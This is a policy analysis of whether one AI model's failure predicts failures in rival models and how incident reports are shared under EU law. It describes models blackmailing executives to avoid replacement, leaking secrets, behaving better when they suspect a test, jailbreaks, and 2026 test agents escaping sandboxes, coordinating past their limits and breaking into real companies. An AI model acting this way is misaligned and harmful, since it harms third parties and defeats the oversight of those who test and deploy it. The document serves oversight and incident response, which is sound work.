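Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software, has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally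 forwards them to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale, and the manufacturer must inform affected users.

The Act therefore requires the vendor to file a report and some of its contents to be shared, both of which CERT/CC could only request. But the information goes to authorities and customers, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell a rival manufacturer that its product may have the same flaw.

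The Act may also miss many problems with AI models. It covers online services mainly when a product depends on them, so it could apply to a chatbot app that people install but not to the same model on a website. And a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own paid account has permission to use the system, though not in that way, so a developer could decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

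## Whether a failure in one AI model predicts the same failure in rival models

A developer that reports a failure in its own model will usually not have tested rival models, unlike the people who found the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note. Whoever receives the report then has to estimate how likely rival models are to have the same fault. Studies have found that models share some kinds of failure much more often than others.

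### The chance that a rival has the fault

Suppose developer A reports a fault, and an authority is deciding whether to write to developer B. The authority needs to compare the chance that B's model has the fault, given that A's does, with B's base rate, which is the chance that B's model has a fault of that kind when nothing is known about A's. The report is a reason to suspect B only if the first chance is higher.

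In this invented example, a tester has checked both models for 40 types of failure.

| | B's model fails | B's model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model fails | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A's model passes | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

B's model fails 22 of the 40 tests, a base rate of 0.55. It fails 18 of the 24 tests that A's model fails, or 0.75, so a report of a failure from A raises the chance that B's model fails the same test from 0.55 to 0.75. If A's model passes a test, the chance that B's fails it drops to 4 in 16, or 0.25. The 0.75 is only informative when compared with the base rate, because if B's model failed 30 of the 40 tests, and was no more likely to fail a test when A's did, the chance would be 0.75 with or without a report.

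Suppose every model on the market fails a particular test. B's chance of failing is 100 percent both before and after A's report, so the report adds no information about whether B's model is weak. It may still help B's engineers if it explains how to reproduce the failure, what causes it or what stopped it.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Even a fault that B very probably has may not justify a warning, since B may already know about it or may be unable to do anything. A warning is worth sending if this product is larger than the cost of checking:

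chance that B has the fault × chance that B has not discovered it × loss that B could avoid

If there is a 40 percent chance that B has missed the fault and the avoidable loss is $500,000, the table's 0.75 gives an expected saving of $150,000 from a check, while the base rate of 0.55 gives $110,000. A $20,000 check is worth making with or without A's report. On these figures, the report would change B's decision only if the check cost between $110,000 and $150,000.

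That comparison assumes B already knew what to check for. Developers can't test for a failure that nobody has thought of, so the description of the failure is often more useful to them than the change in the odds.

A weakness can also be universal and still not deserve a warning. If every developer has known about it for years, the chance that B has missed it might be only 2 percent. B's expected loss is then $10,000, half the cost of the check. The loss should include harm to the public, which B may not have to pay for, so an authority could reasonably want B to make a check that B would skip if it counted only its own losses.

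### Why separately trained models might fail alike

Rival models can share a fault when their developers use similar data, methods or software. Developers train on much of the same public text, so the same myths and outdated code examples can end up in several models. They also typically teach a model to predict text and then adjust it according to ratings of its answers. If the raters like flattery, several companies can produce flattering models without copying one another. Developers may also run the same open-source software, buy training data from the same suppliers, or train on a rival model's answers, including its mistakes.

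Other causes are specific to one developer, which may write a careless hidden instruction for its chatbot, leave a gap in a filter, choose an unusual mix of training data or introduce a bug into its training code. Rivals are not especially likely to have done the same. If an authority knew the cause of a failure, it could often decide whether to warn others without statistics, but developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved.

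A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its traits, but whether it does depends heavily on the details. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They prompted one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it produced something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes took on the trait, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

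Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the two models came from different base models, meaning the models developers start with before adjusting them for a particular use. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of adjusting a model with little computation by training a small set of added numbers. If a trait spread in this way, an authority should warn companies that build on the same base model. A rival that trained its own base model would face much less risk from hidden traits, though its model could still pick up visible mistakes from copied answers.

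### Shared mistakes on test questions

Most of the measurements come from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can easily compare thousands of answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

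Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A common architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such a close match suggests a common origin, which an authority with only a public list of suppliers would have missed.

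These figures don't give the chance that B fails when A does, because they start from questions that both models got wrong. Random choice is also a low baseline, because question writers make some wrong answers tempting, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure, called error consistency, that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. Error consistency removes that expected agreement:

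(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the table of 40 failures, the models have the same result on 30 tests, an agreement rate of 0.75. Chance alone would give a rate of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51, so the score is (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

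The study then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. That would fit with similar training methods making rivals more alike, but the study did not test causes and covered only multiple-choice questions.

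Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, repeated the exercise on newer models and accounted for tempting wrong answers. They gave 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, questions from ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For every pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of cases in which at least one was wrong. They then subtracted the share they would expect given the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models gave each wrong answer.

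Shared errors remained above chance, but only slightly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, the pairs of models that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. To measure how alike two models wrote, Tieman and Markou had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then compared the answers using a file-compression program, which can shrink two texts more when it compresses them together if they share patterns. They adjusted the result for how often each model used each character. Similarity of meaning, the more usual measure, hardly predicted shared errors, with averages of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

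An authority could use the compression method to decide which rivals to contact first, though not which to leave out, because the method needs only a model's ordinary answers and no access to its internals. The evidence is too weak for ruling rivals out. After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between models' differences in writing and their shared errors was only −0.22, and it was statistically significant on four of the ten benchmarks.

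Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model failed, about three times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. The pattern held on a second set of mathematics problems but not in other subjects, and the estimate is rough because there were so few joint failures. An earlier version of the analysis gave a ratio of 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation. If the same pattern is true of safety failures, more of them will be universal than comparisons between pairs suggest, and a report of a universal failure is useful only for its details.

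How closely two models' errors match depends as much on the task as on which models are compared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, with Claude and Gemini at 0.74. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event will surprise any sensible forecaster in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks of a different kind, and the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of just 0.12. A cluster of weaker models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90. An authority that receives a report evidently cannot look up a single figure for how alike Claude and Gemini are.

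### Software packages that do not exist

AI models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices can publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next programmer who follows those instructions will install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) looked for invented package names in 199,840 responses from five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026. It checked the names against the live registries for Python and JavaScript packages. All five models had 104 invented names in common. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware.

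This is a much better basis for a warning than a correlation between test scores, because it gives developers a list of names to check. A developer can search its own model's output for the 104 names in an afternoon and block them without knowing why the model produces them. The registries should also receive the warning, since they could protect every developer's customers at once by refusing to let anyone register the names.

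An authority might worry that publishing a list would help attackers. The researchers tested this in a preregistered experiment and found that publishing invented names did not measurably speed up the registration of those names. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and other kinds of flaw may be more tempting to attackers.

### Blackmail and leaks in simulated companies

Regulators worry most about harmful actions, more than about wrong answers. In 2025 Anthropic ran what is probably the closest existing experiment to a relay, testing 16 models from several developers as email assistants in fictional companies. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios until two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, were more likely to misbehave. They then ran the same scenarios on the other developers' models.

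In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In another, a rival company asked the model for secret military blueprints. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its instructions conflicted with the company's new strategy, and ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the results for eight of the 16 models.

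| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0 | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 | 44% |

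Six of the nine models from other developers resorted to blackmail in more than half of the runs when they faced both pressures. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers called the consistency "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". That is a fair conclusion about whether the behavior can occur. The misbehavior wasn't random either, since it almost vanished from every model when the researchers removed both pressures.

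The rates, however, varied widely between models. Without the conflicting goal, only four of the nine outside models blackmailed in more than half of the runs, and GPT-4.1 fell from 80 percent to about zero. A developer of Qwen3 who heard about the blackmail and ran only that test might have felt reassured, though the same model leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs. Rates also varied within one company, with Claude Haiku 3.5 blackmailing in 10 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 96 percent.

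The experiment doesn't provide the base rate either, because the researchers looked for scenarios in which Claude misbehaved and, as they acknowledge, did not look for any in which rivals misbehaved and Claude didn't. In the table of 40 failures, they filled in the row in which A's model fails and left the other row empty. The scenarios were also artificial, since the researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

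A developer that repeats such a test and sees no failure can't be sure that its model is sound, because the model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

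*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and leak scenarios on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none of them did anything harmful. They either refused or reached the response length limit while still arguing against the harmful act. Developers may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may have learned these particular scenarios, which had been public for a year. The paper calls for "harder, less-public scenarios". It also ran each version only three times, and a model that blackmails in a third of runs has a 30 percent chance of not doing so in any of three runs.

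Remedies may carry over between developers better than failure rates do. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gomez gave ten models an official channel for raising concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.7 percent of runs to 1.2 percent. But two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used sensitive information as leverage even when nothing threatened them. The channel might not prevent that, and a developer that adopted it without testing its own model would not know whether it did.

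### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some outside filters so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI (2025) used 13 scenarios in which a model could gain by breaking a promise, sabotaging a task or lying about its work, and ran each 100 times. It had developed almost all of them against its own smaller models, yet OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models performed almost equally on average. However, each model did especially well or badly on particular scenarios. Someone who knew that an OpenAI model had failed could reasonably expect a Claude model to fail in at least one scenario, but would have had trouble predicting which.

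In other cases, rival models failed in opposite ways. When the models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up, OpenAI's o3 usually answered and was often wrong. The Claude models made fewer false statements but refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. A report from OpenAI about invented facts would have led Anthropic to look for false answers when the problem in its own models was too many refusals.

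*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, found that every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Several models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions, often after advising them to seek help.

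Models from the same company differed in how willing they were to help with harmful requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with obviously dangerous projects, and Claude Opus 4 did so less readily. OpenAI's o3 was about as cautious as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which it resembled more than it did GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. An authority that warned only the maker's closest imitators, or only companies with similar products, could therefore easily warn the wrong companies.

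The exercise also showed how hard it is to apply a test built for one company's models to another's. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6 percent of all conversations. For the blackmail tests, Anthropic had to change the setup for o3 and o4-mini. After the change, o3 blackmailed in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Bowman and colleagues advise readers to treat such results as proof that a behavior exists, not as a measure of how badly one model behaves compared with another. All of these models are more than a year old, and both companies have since released successors.

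### Getting past safety rules

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of leading systems since November 2023. In every system they tested, the testers found at least one universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Because every tested system had one, a developer that reports a universal jailbreak in its own model gives its rivals no new information about whether theirs have one.

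The finding doesn't mean that the same technique worked on every system. The UK government says protection still varies between companies. Computer Weekly reported that the time the testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Hearing about a technique that took an expert hours to find is more useful to a rival company than hearing about one that took minutes, because the rival is less likely to have found it already.

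Some jailbreak techniques carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text computed to bypass the safeguards of openly available models could also bypass those of closed commercial ones. Developers had time to respond, but nearly two years later the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note still worked on different companies' chatbots.

In OpenAI's tests, one simple way of rewording a request often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and was also the most effective attack on the two Claude models, while o3 mostly resisted it. In another test, seven models had to tutor students in math without giving away answers, despite attempts to talk them out of it. Seven attempts failed against every model, and the most successful attempt worked on six of the seven. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, had nearly opposite weaknesses. Sonnet was more likely to accept a claim that the rules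 had changed during the conversation, and o3 was more likely to give way to an appeal to authority or sympathy.

A developer warned about the exact wording that fooled a rival's model should therefore also test variations of it. If Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4 only against the appeals that worked on o3, it would have got a good result and missed Sonnet's weakness.

### Which failures justify a warning

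A failure in one model most reliably predicts the same failure in a rival when both developers use the same faulty component, such as a software library, a purchased dataset or an open base model. A developer that receives a warning can check its records in minutes, and if it uses the faulty version, it very probably has the fault. Finding the affected developers is harder because developers keep their suppliers and data secret. An authority may have to warn all of them and leave each to check, though the warning won't apply to most.

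Lists of invented package names pass the sender's test almost as easily, because the check takes little effort and current models from different developers have been shown to share the fault. The same would be true of any failure that a developer can describe as an exact output to search for.

A new technique for getting past safety rules is worth sending privately even if nobody has tried it on a second model, because it takes little effort to try and could do great harm. The sender should include enough detail for recipients to build variations. If the authority can report only that one more model has proved vulnerable, it should not send a warning.

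When an AI agent takes a harmful action, the scenario and any remedy are worth sending to rival developers, but the agent's failure rate is of little use to them. A rival model's rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 percent, and a small change to the scenario can shift it across most of that range. Each developer has to run the scenario many times on its own model, with variations that are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

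Sycophancy is so common that developers would learn little about their own models from another report of it. They would learn more from a company that had largely avoided it, as OpenAI did with o3, if that company could explain how. Incident laws don't cover such reports, because nothing went wrong.

Some failures depend on a developer's own choices, such as how readily its model refuses to answer, what its hidden instructions allow and what its filters miss. A rival's report of such a failure is weak evidence about other models and can mislead, so each developer has to test for these failures itself. An authority should pass on such a report only if the reporting developer traces the failure to something that other developers also use or do.

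## Who was told about the 2026 breaches during AI testing

By the end of July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Most of the known cases came from tests built by one outside company, Irregular, which evaluates new models for all four developers. Sharing a supplier is a good reason for developers to warn their rivals. A warning reached them within about two weeks of the first public report, through company blog posts and from Irregular. No public body is known to have played a part.

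In these tests, the agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. To measure everything the model can do, testers often turn off the filters that would block such requests from customers. Safety then depends on keeping the agent away from real computers.

OpenAI has two columns in the table because it had two separate incidents. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, from OpenAI's own test environment, and one of its models broke into a website during one of Irregular's tests.

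| | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic (three cases) | OpenAI (Irregular test) | Meta | Google (three cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | From April | No date given | No date given | May |
| Test environment | OpenAI's own | Irregular's | Irregular's | Irregular's | Irregular's |
| How the developer found out | Own investigation, July 20 | Own search, July 23–24 | Irregular, July 29 | Irregular, apparently late July | Irregular, late July at the latest |
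| Notice to victims | July 20, after Hugging Face had detected the attack itself | July 27; one of three still not reached on July 30 | By August 4 | By August 14 | Yes; no date given |
| Notice to an authority | None known | None known | None known | None known | Unnamed "authorities"; no date given |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 | August 5, after a press report | September 18, after a press report |
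| First known action by another developer | Anthropic began searching its records on July 23 | OpenAI, already warned by Irregular, announced a review of outside testing on August 4 | None known | None known | None known |

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and June, as well as the days when OpenAI was deciding whom to tell.

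### How the warning spread

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behavior in one of its tests. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had stored, then asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators, who were looking into the same attack, knew that an attacker had taken them.

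OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have been able to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the review was a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began, and by the next day it had identified three breaches, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed the breaches.

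Anthropic therefore got the warning from the public post of July 21. OpenAI had not written to Anthropic, and nobody had asked Anthropic to search those records. Without the post, Anthropic might not have searched them for months.

The next stage was more like the rules for nuclear suppliers, which may require a firm that sells a defective part to warn the plants that bought it. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on July 27. Irregular knew which other developers had used the same tests, and it told OpenAI on July 29, according to OpenAI (2026). It also notified Meta, according to a Meta spokesperson cited in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular has said it informed every affected developer in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

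Irregular messaged OpenAI 13 days after Hugging Face's announcement. The NRC took 31 days to send its notice about the broken conductor at Byron, which was quick for the NRC.

### Where it stopped

Irregular could warn its customers, but it had no reason to contact developers that used other testing companies. Those developers had to rely on what the affected companies chose to publish. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews, but none had to do one or disclose what it found.

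Google published nothing for about seven weeks, then confirmed its three cases on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had decided that the breaches did not warrant disclosure because they did no harm and the model stopped once it recognized that the systems were real. It is good news that the model stopped itself, and other developers would have had reason to ask how Google had trained it. A rule of disclosing only harmful events would also leave near misses unreported, including the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

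In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. On August 14 it published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google's confirmation came five weeks later. Clients would be unlikely to hire an evaluator that announced their failures, so an evaluator has good commercial reasons to let them speak first. This makes it a poor choice as an industry's only channel for warnings.

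These accounts hardly mention public authorities. As of August 18, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A Google spokesperson later said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but the article does not say which ones or when. It isn't clear that any developer had to report, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that OpenAI arguably did not. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to have the power to share what they learn with vulnerable companies.

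The companies did much of the relaying themselves. They found failures, worked out that others might share them, and sent messages. But recipients had no duty to respond, and no one had the job of checking what they did. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, and Semafor reported that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that Irregular's account included no dates, no name of anyone responsible for the repairs and no way to verify them. Anthropic went further and was voluntarily arranging for METR to review its transcripts. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth breach.

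### One evaluator and several explanations

Irregular built the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's breaches occurred, as well as OpenAI's smaller one. In all of these tests, the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. Irregular told Gold that Meta's case was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and it later said the same about Google's.

In some of the breaches, Irregular had invented a company as a target, and the name turned out to match a real website. This happened in one of Anthropic's cases, in OpenAI's, in at least one of Google's and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in Meta's. Irregular writes that different models targeted the real site and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Models from competing developers may therefore have broken into the same company, one after another.

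Anthropic says that each of its three breaches began in a different fictional scenario, so Irregular goes too far when it traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and treats the disclosures as not materially separate incidents. Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A developer warned only about the unlucky name would check for that name and miss the open connection behind the other breaches.

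The companies also divide the blame differently. Meta attributes its breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI describes a mistake in the testing environment, but promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access and monitoring. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which it says either company could have caught by reviewing the logs. It is making repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular admits human error in choosing the name and says it will document each test's setup more clearly with its customers.

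These differences affect who needed to be warned. If the fault was entirely Irregular's, Irregular could fix it for everyone, and developers needed only to look for past damage. But if developers had also failed to check what an outside tester was doing with their models, the same thing could happen with another tester, so developers that had never hired Irregular needed the warning too. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation, because Anthropic admits that its own checks could have caught the problem.

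The models' behavior is harder to compare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled experiment. Irregular thinks the incident is weak evidence about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have got in.

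The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute also found that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of its tests. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, according to its blog post, which CyberScoop quoted.

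### What an earlier notice could have changed

Nobody sent an earlier notice, so any answer is inference. It depends mostly on when somebody knew enough to write one.

Anthropic's first breach happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it until July, so neither could have reported it sooner. If one of them had read the logs in April, and Irregular had warned its customers as quickly as it did in July, Google's tests in May would probably have run without the open connection. The fault lasted about three months because nobody detected it, and a duty to report would have shortened that time only if it had also led someone to look for breaches.

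OpenAI had problems it could have reported earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigated an alert and decided that the test could continue. On July 5, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

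OpenAI did send one prompt warning during this period, on July 6, when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package software. Engineers have an established way to report a software flaw, and they know whom to tell. There was no similar way to report the other half of the discovery, that agents under test were cooperating to get past the limits on them.

If OpenAI had told other developers about this in late May and suggested that they search their own test records, Anthropic might have begun its review eight weeks earlier. It would probably have found the April breach, and Irregular could have closed the connection in June instead of July. The public accounts don't date all the break-ins, so we can't tell how many this would have prevented.

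A notice to competitors would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI, which was running the test, could have protected Hugging Face better by keeping the test switched off after July 5. A message to Hugging Face might have helped, since OpenAI's agents had already used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 26. But OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, and its report doesn't make clear whether anyone at the company knew about the credentials at the time.

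An early notice may well have been too vague to act on. In late May, OpenAI could have said little more than that some agents had left notes and got online. Even in early July, the managers handling incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant, even though they had the evidence on their own servers. A rival with only a short description would have had less reason to worry. OpenAI has since revealed that its agents broke into RubyGems, a community-run software service, in May, as Engadget reported. Naming RubyGems as a victim would have made a notice harder to ignore, but OpenAI may not have known about that breach yet.

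The difference in causes is another reason for doubt. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". An authority that warned others only about faults with the same cause would have had no grounds to send OpenAI's report, which described a software flaw, to Anthropic, whose agents had found an open connection. Yet Anthropic found its breaches within two days because it searched for agents that had reached the internet, not for the flaw OpenAI had described. A notice in May could have asked for the same search without explaining any cause.

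It is less certain that developers would have bothered to look. By the time Anthropic began looking, OpenAI's agents had attacked a well-known company and both companies had announced it. Anthropic's speed in July is therefore weak evidence of how any developer would have treated a confidential letter two months earlier, when there was no known victim and reporters weren't asking questions.

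## What the EU AI Office may do with an incident report

Senior European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the breaches disclosed in July 2026 before announcing them, according to a Reuters report relayed in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The Commission's AI Office was therefore well placed to notice a pattern. The NRC took six years to connect three reports about broken phases, while the Commission heard about escaped agents from two rival developers within about ten days. The AI Act doesn't require the Office to warn other developers in such a case, but it probably allows a warning as long as the Office doesn't reveal what the reporting company is entitled to keep secret.

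### What developers must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

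DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

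The harm must actually have happened, so a near miss like the 1977 event at Davis-Besse would not count.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. Under Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the deadlines are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

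| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

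A report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must also analyze the root cause and can recommend what the authorities should do. An engineer writing a warning would want most of this. But the developer doesn't have to consider whether its rivals' models might have the same fault, so the Office would have to work that out itself.

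The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file one.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that another part of the Code covers near misses. A developer must reassess its safety framework, the document describing how it manages severe risks, if serious incidents or near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. It must then give the Office any updated framework within five business days. The Office could therefore learn of a near miss from a revised framework, but only if the developer explained what prompted the revision.

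### Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 separately requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. They must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

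Under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, if an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 also required national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. Legislators evidently considered who else should hear of a report, but they did not require authorities to tell other companies.

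Few Article 73 reports are likely to arrive soon. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission's later Omnibus proposal, available on the parliamentary document platform IPEX, listed the guidance as still in preparation.

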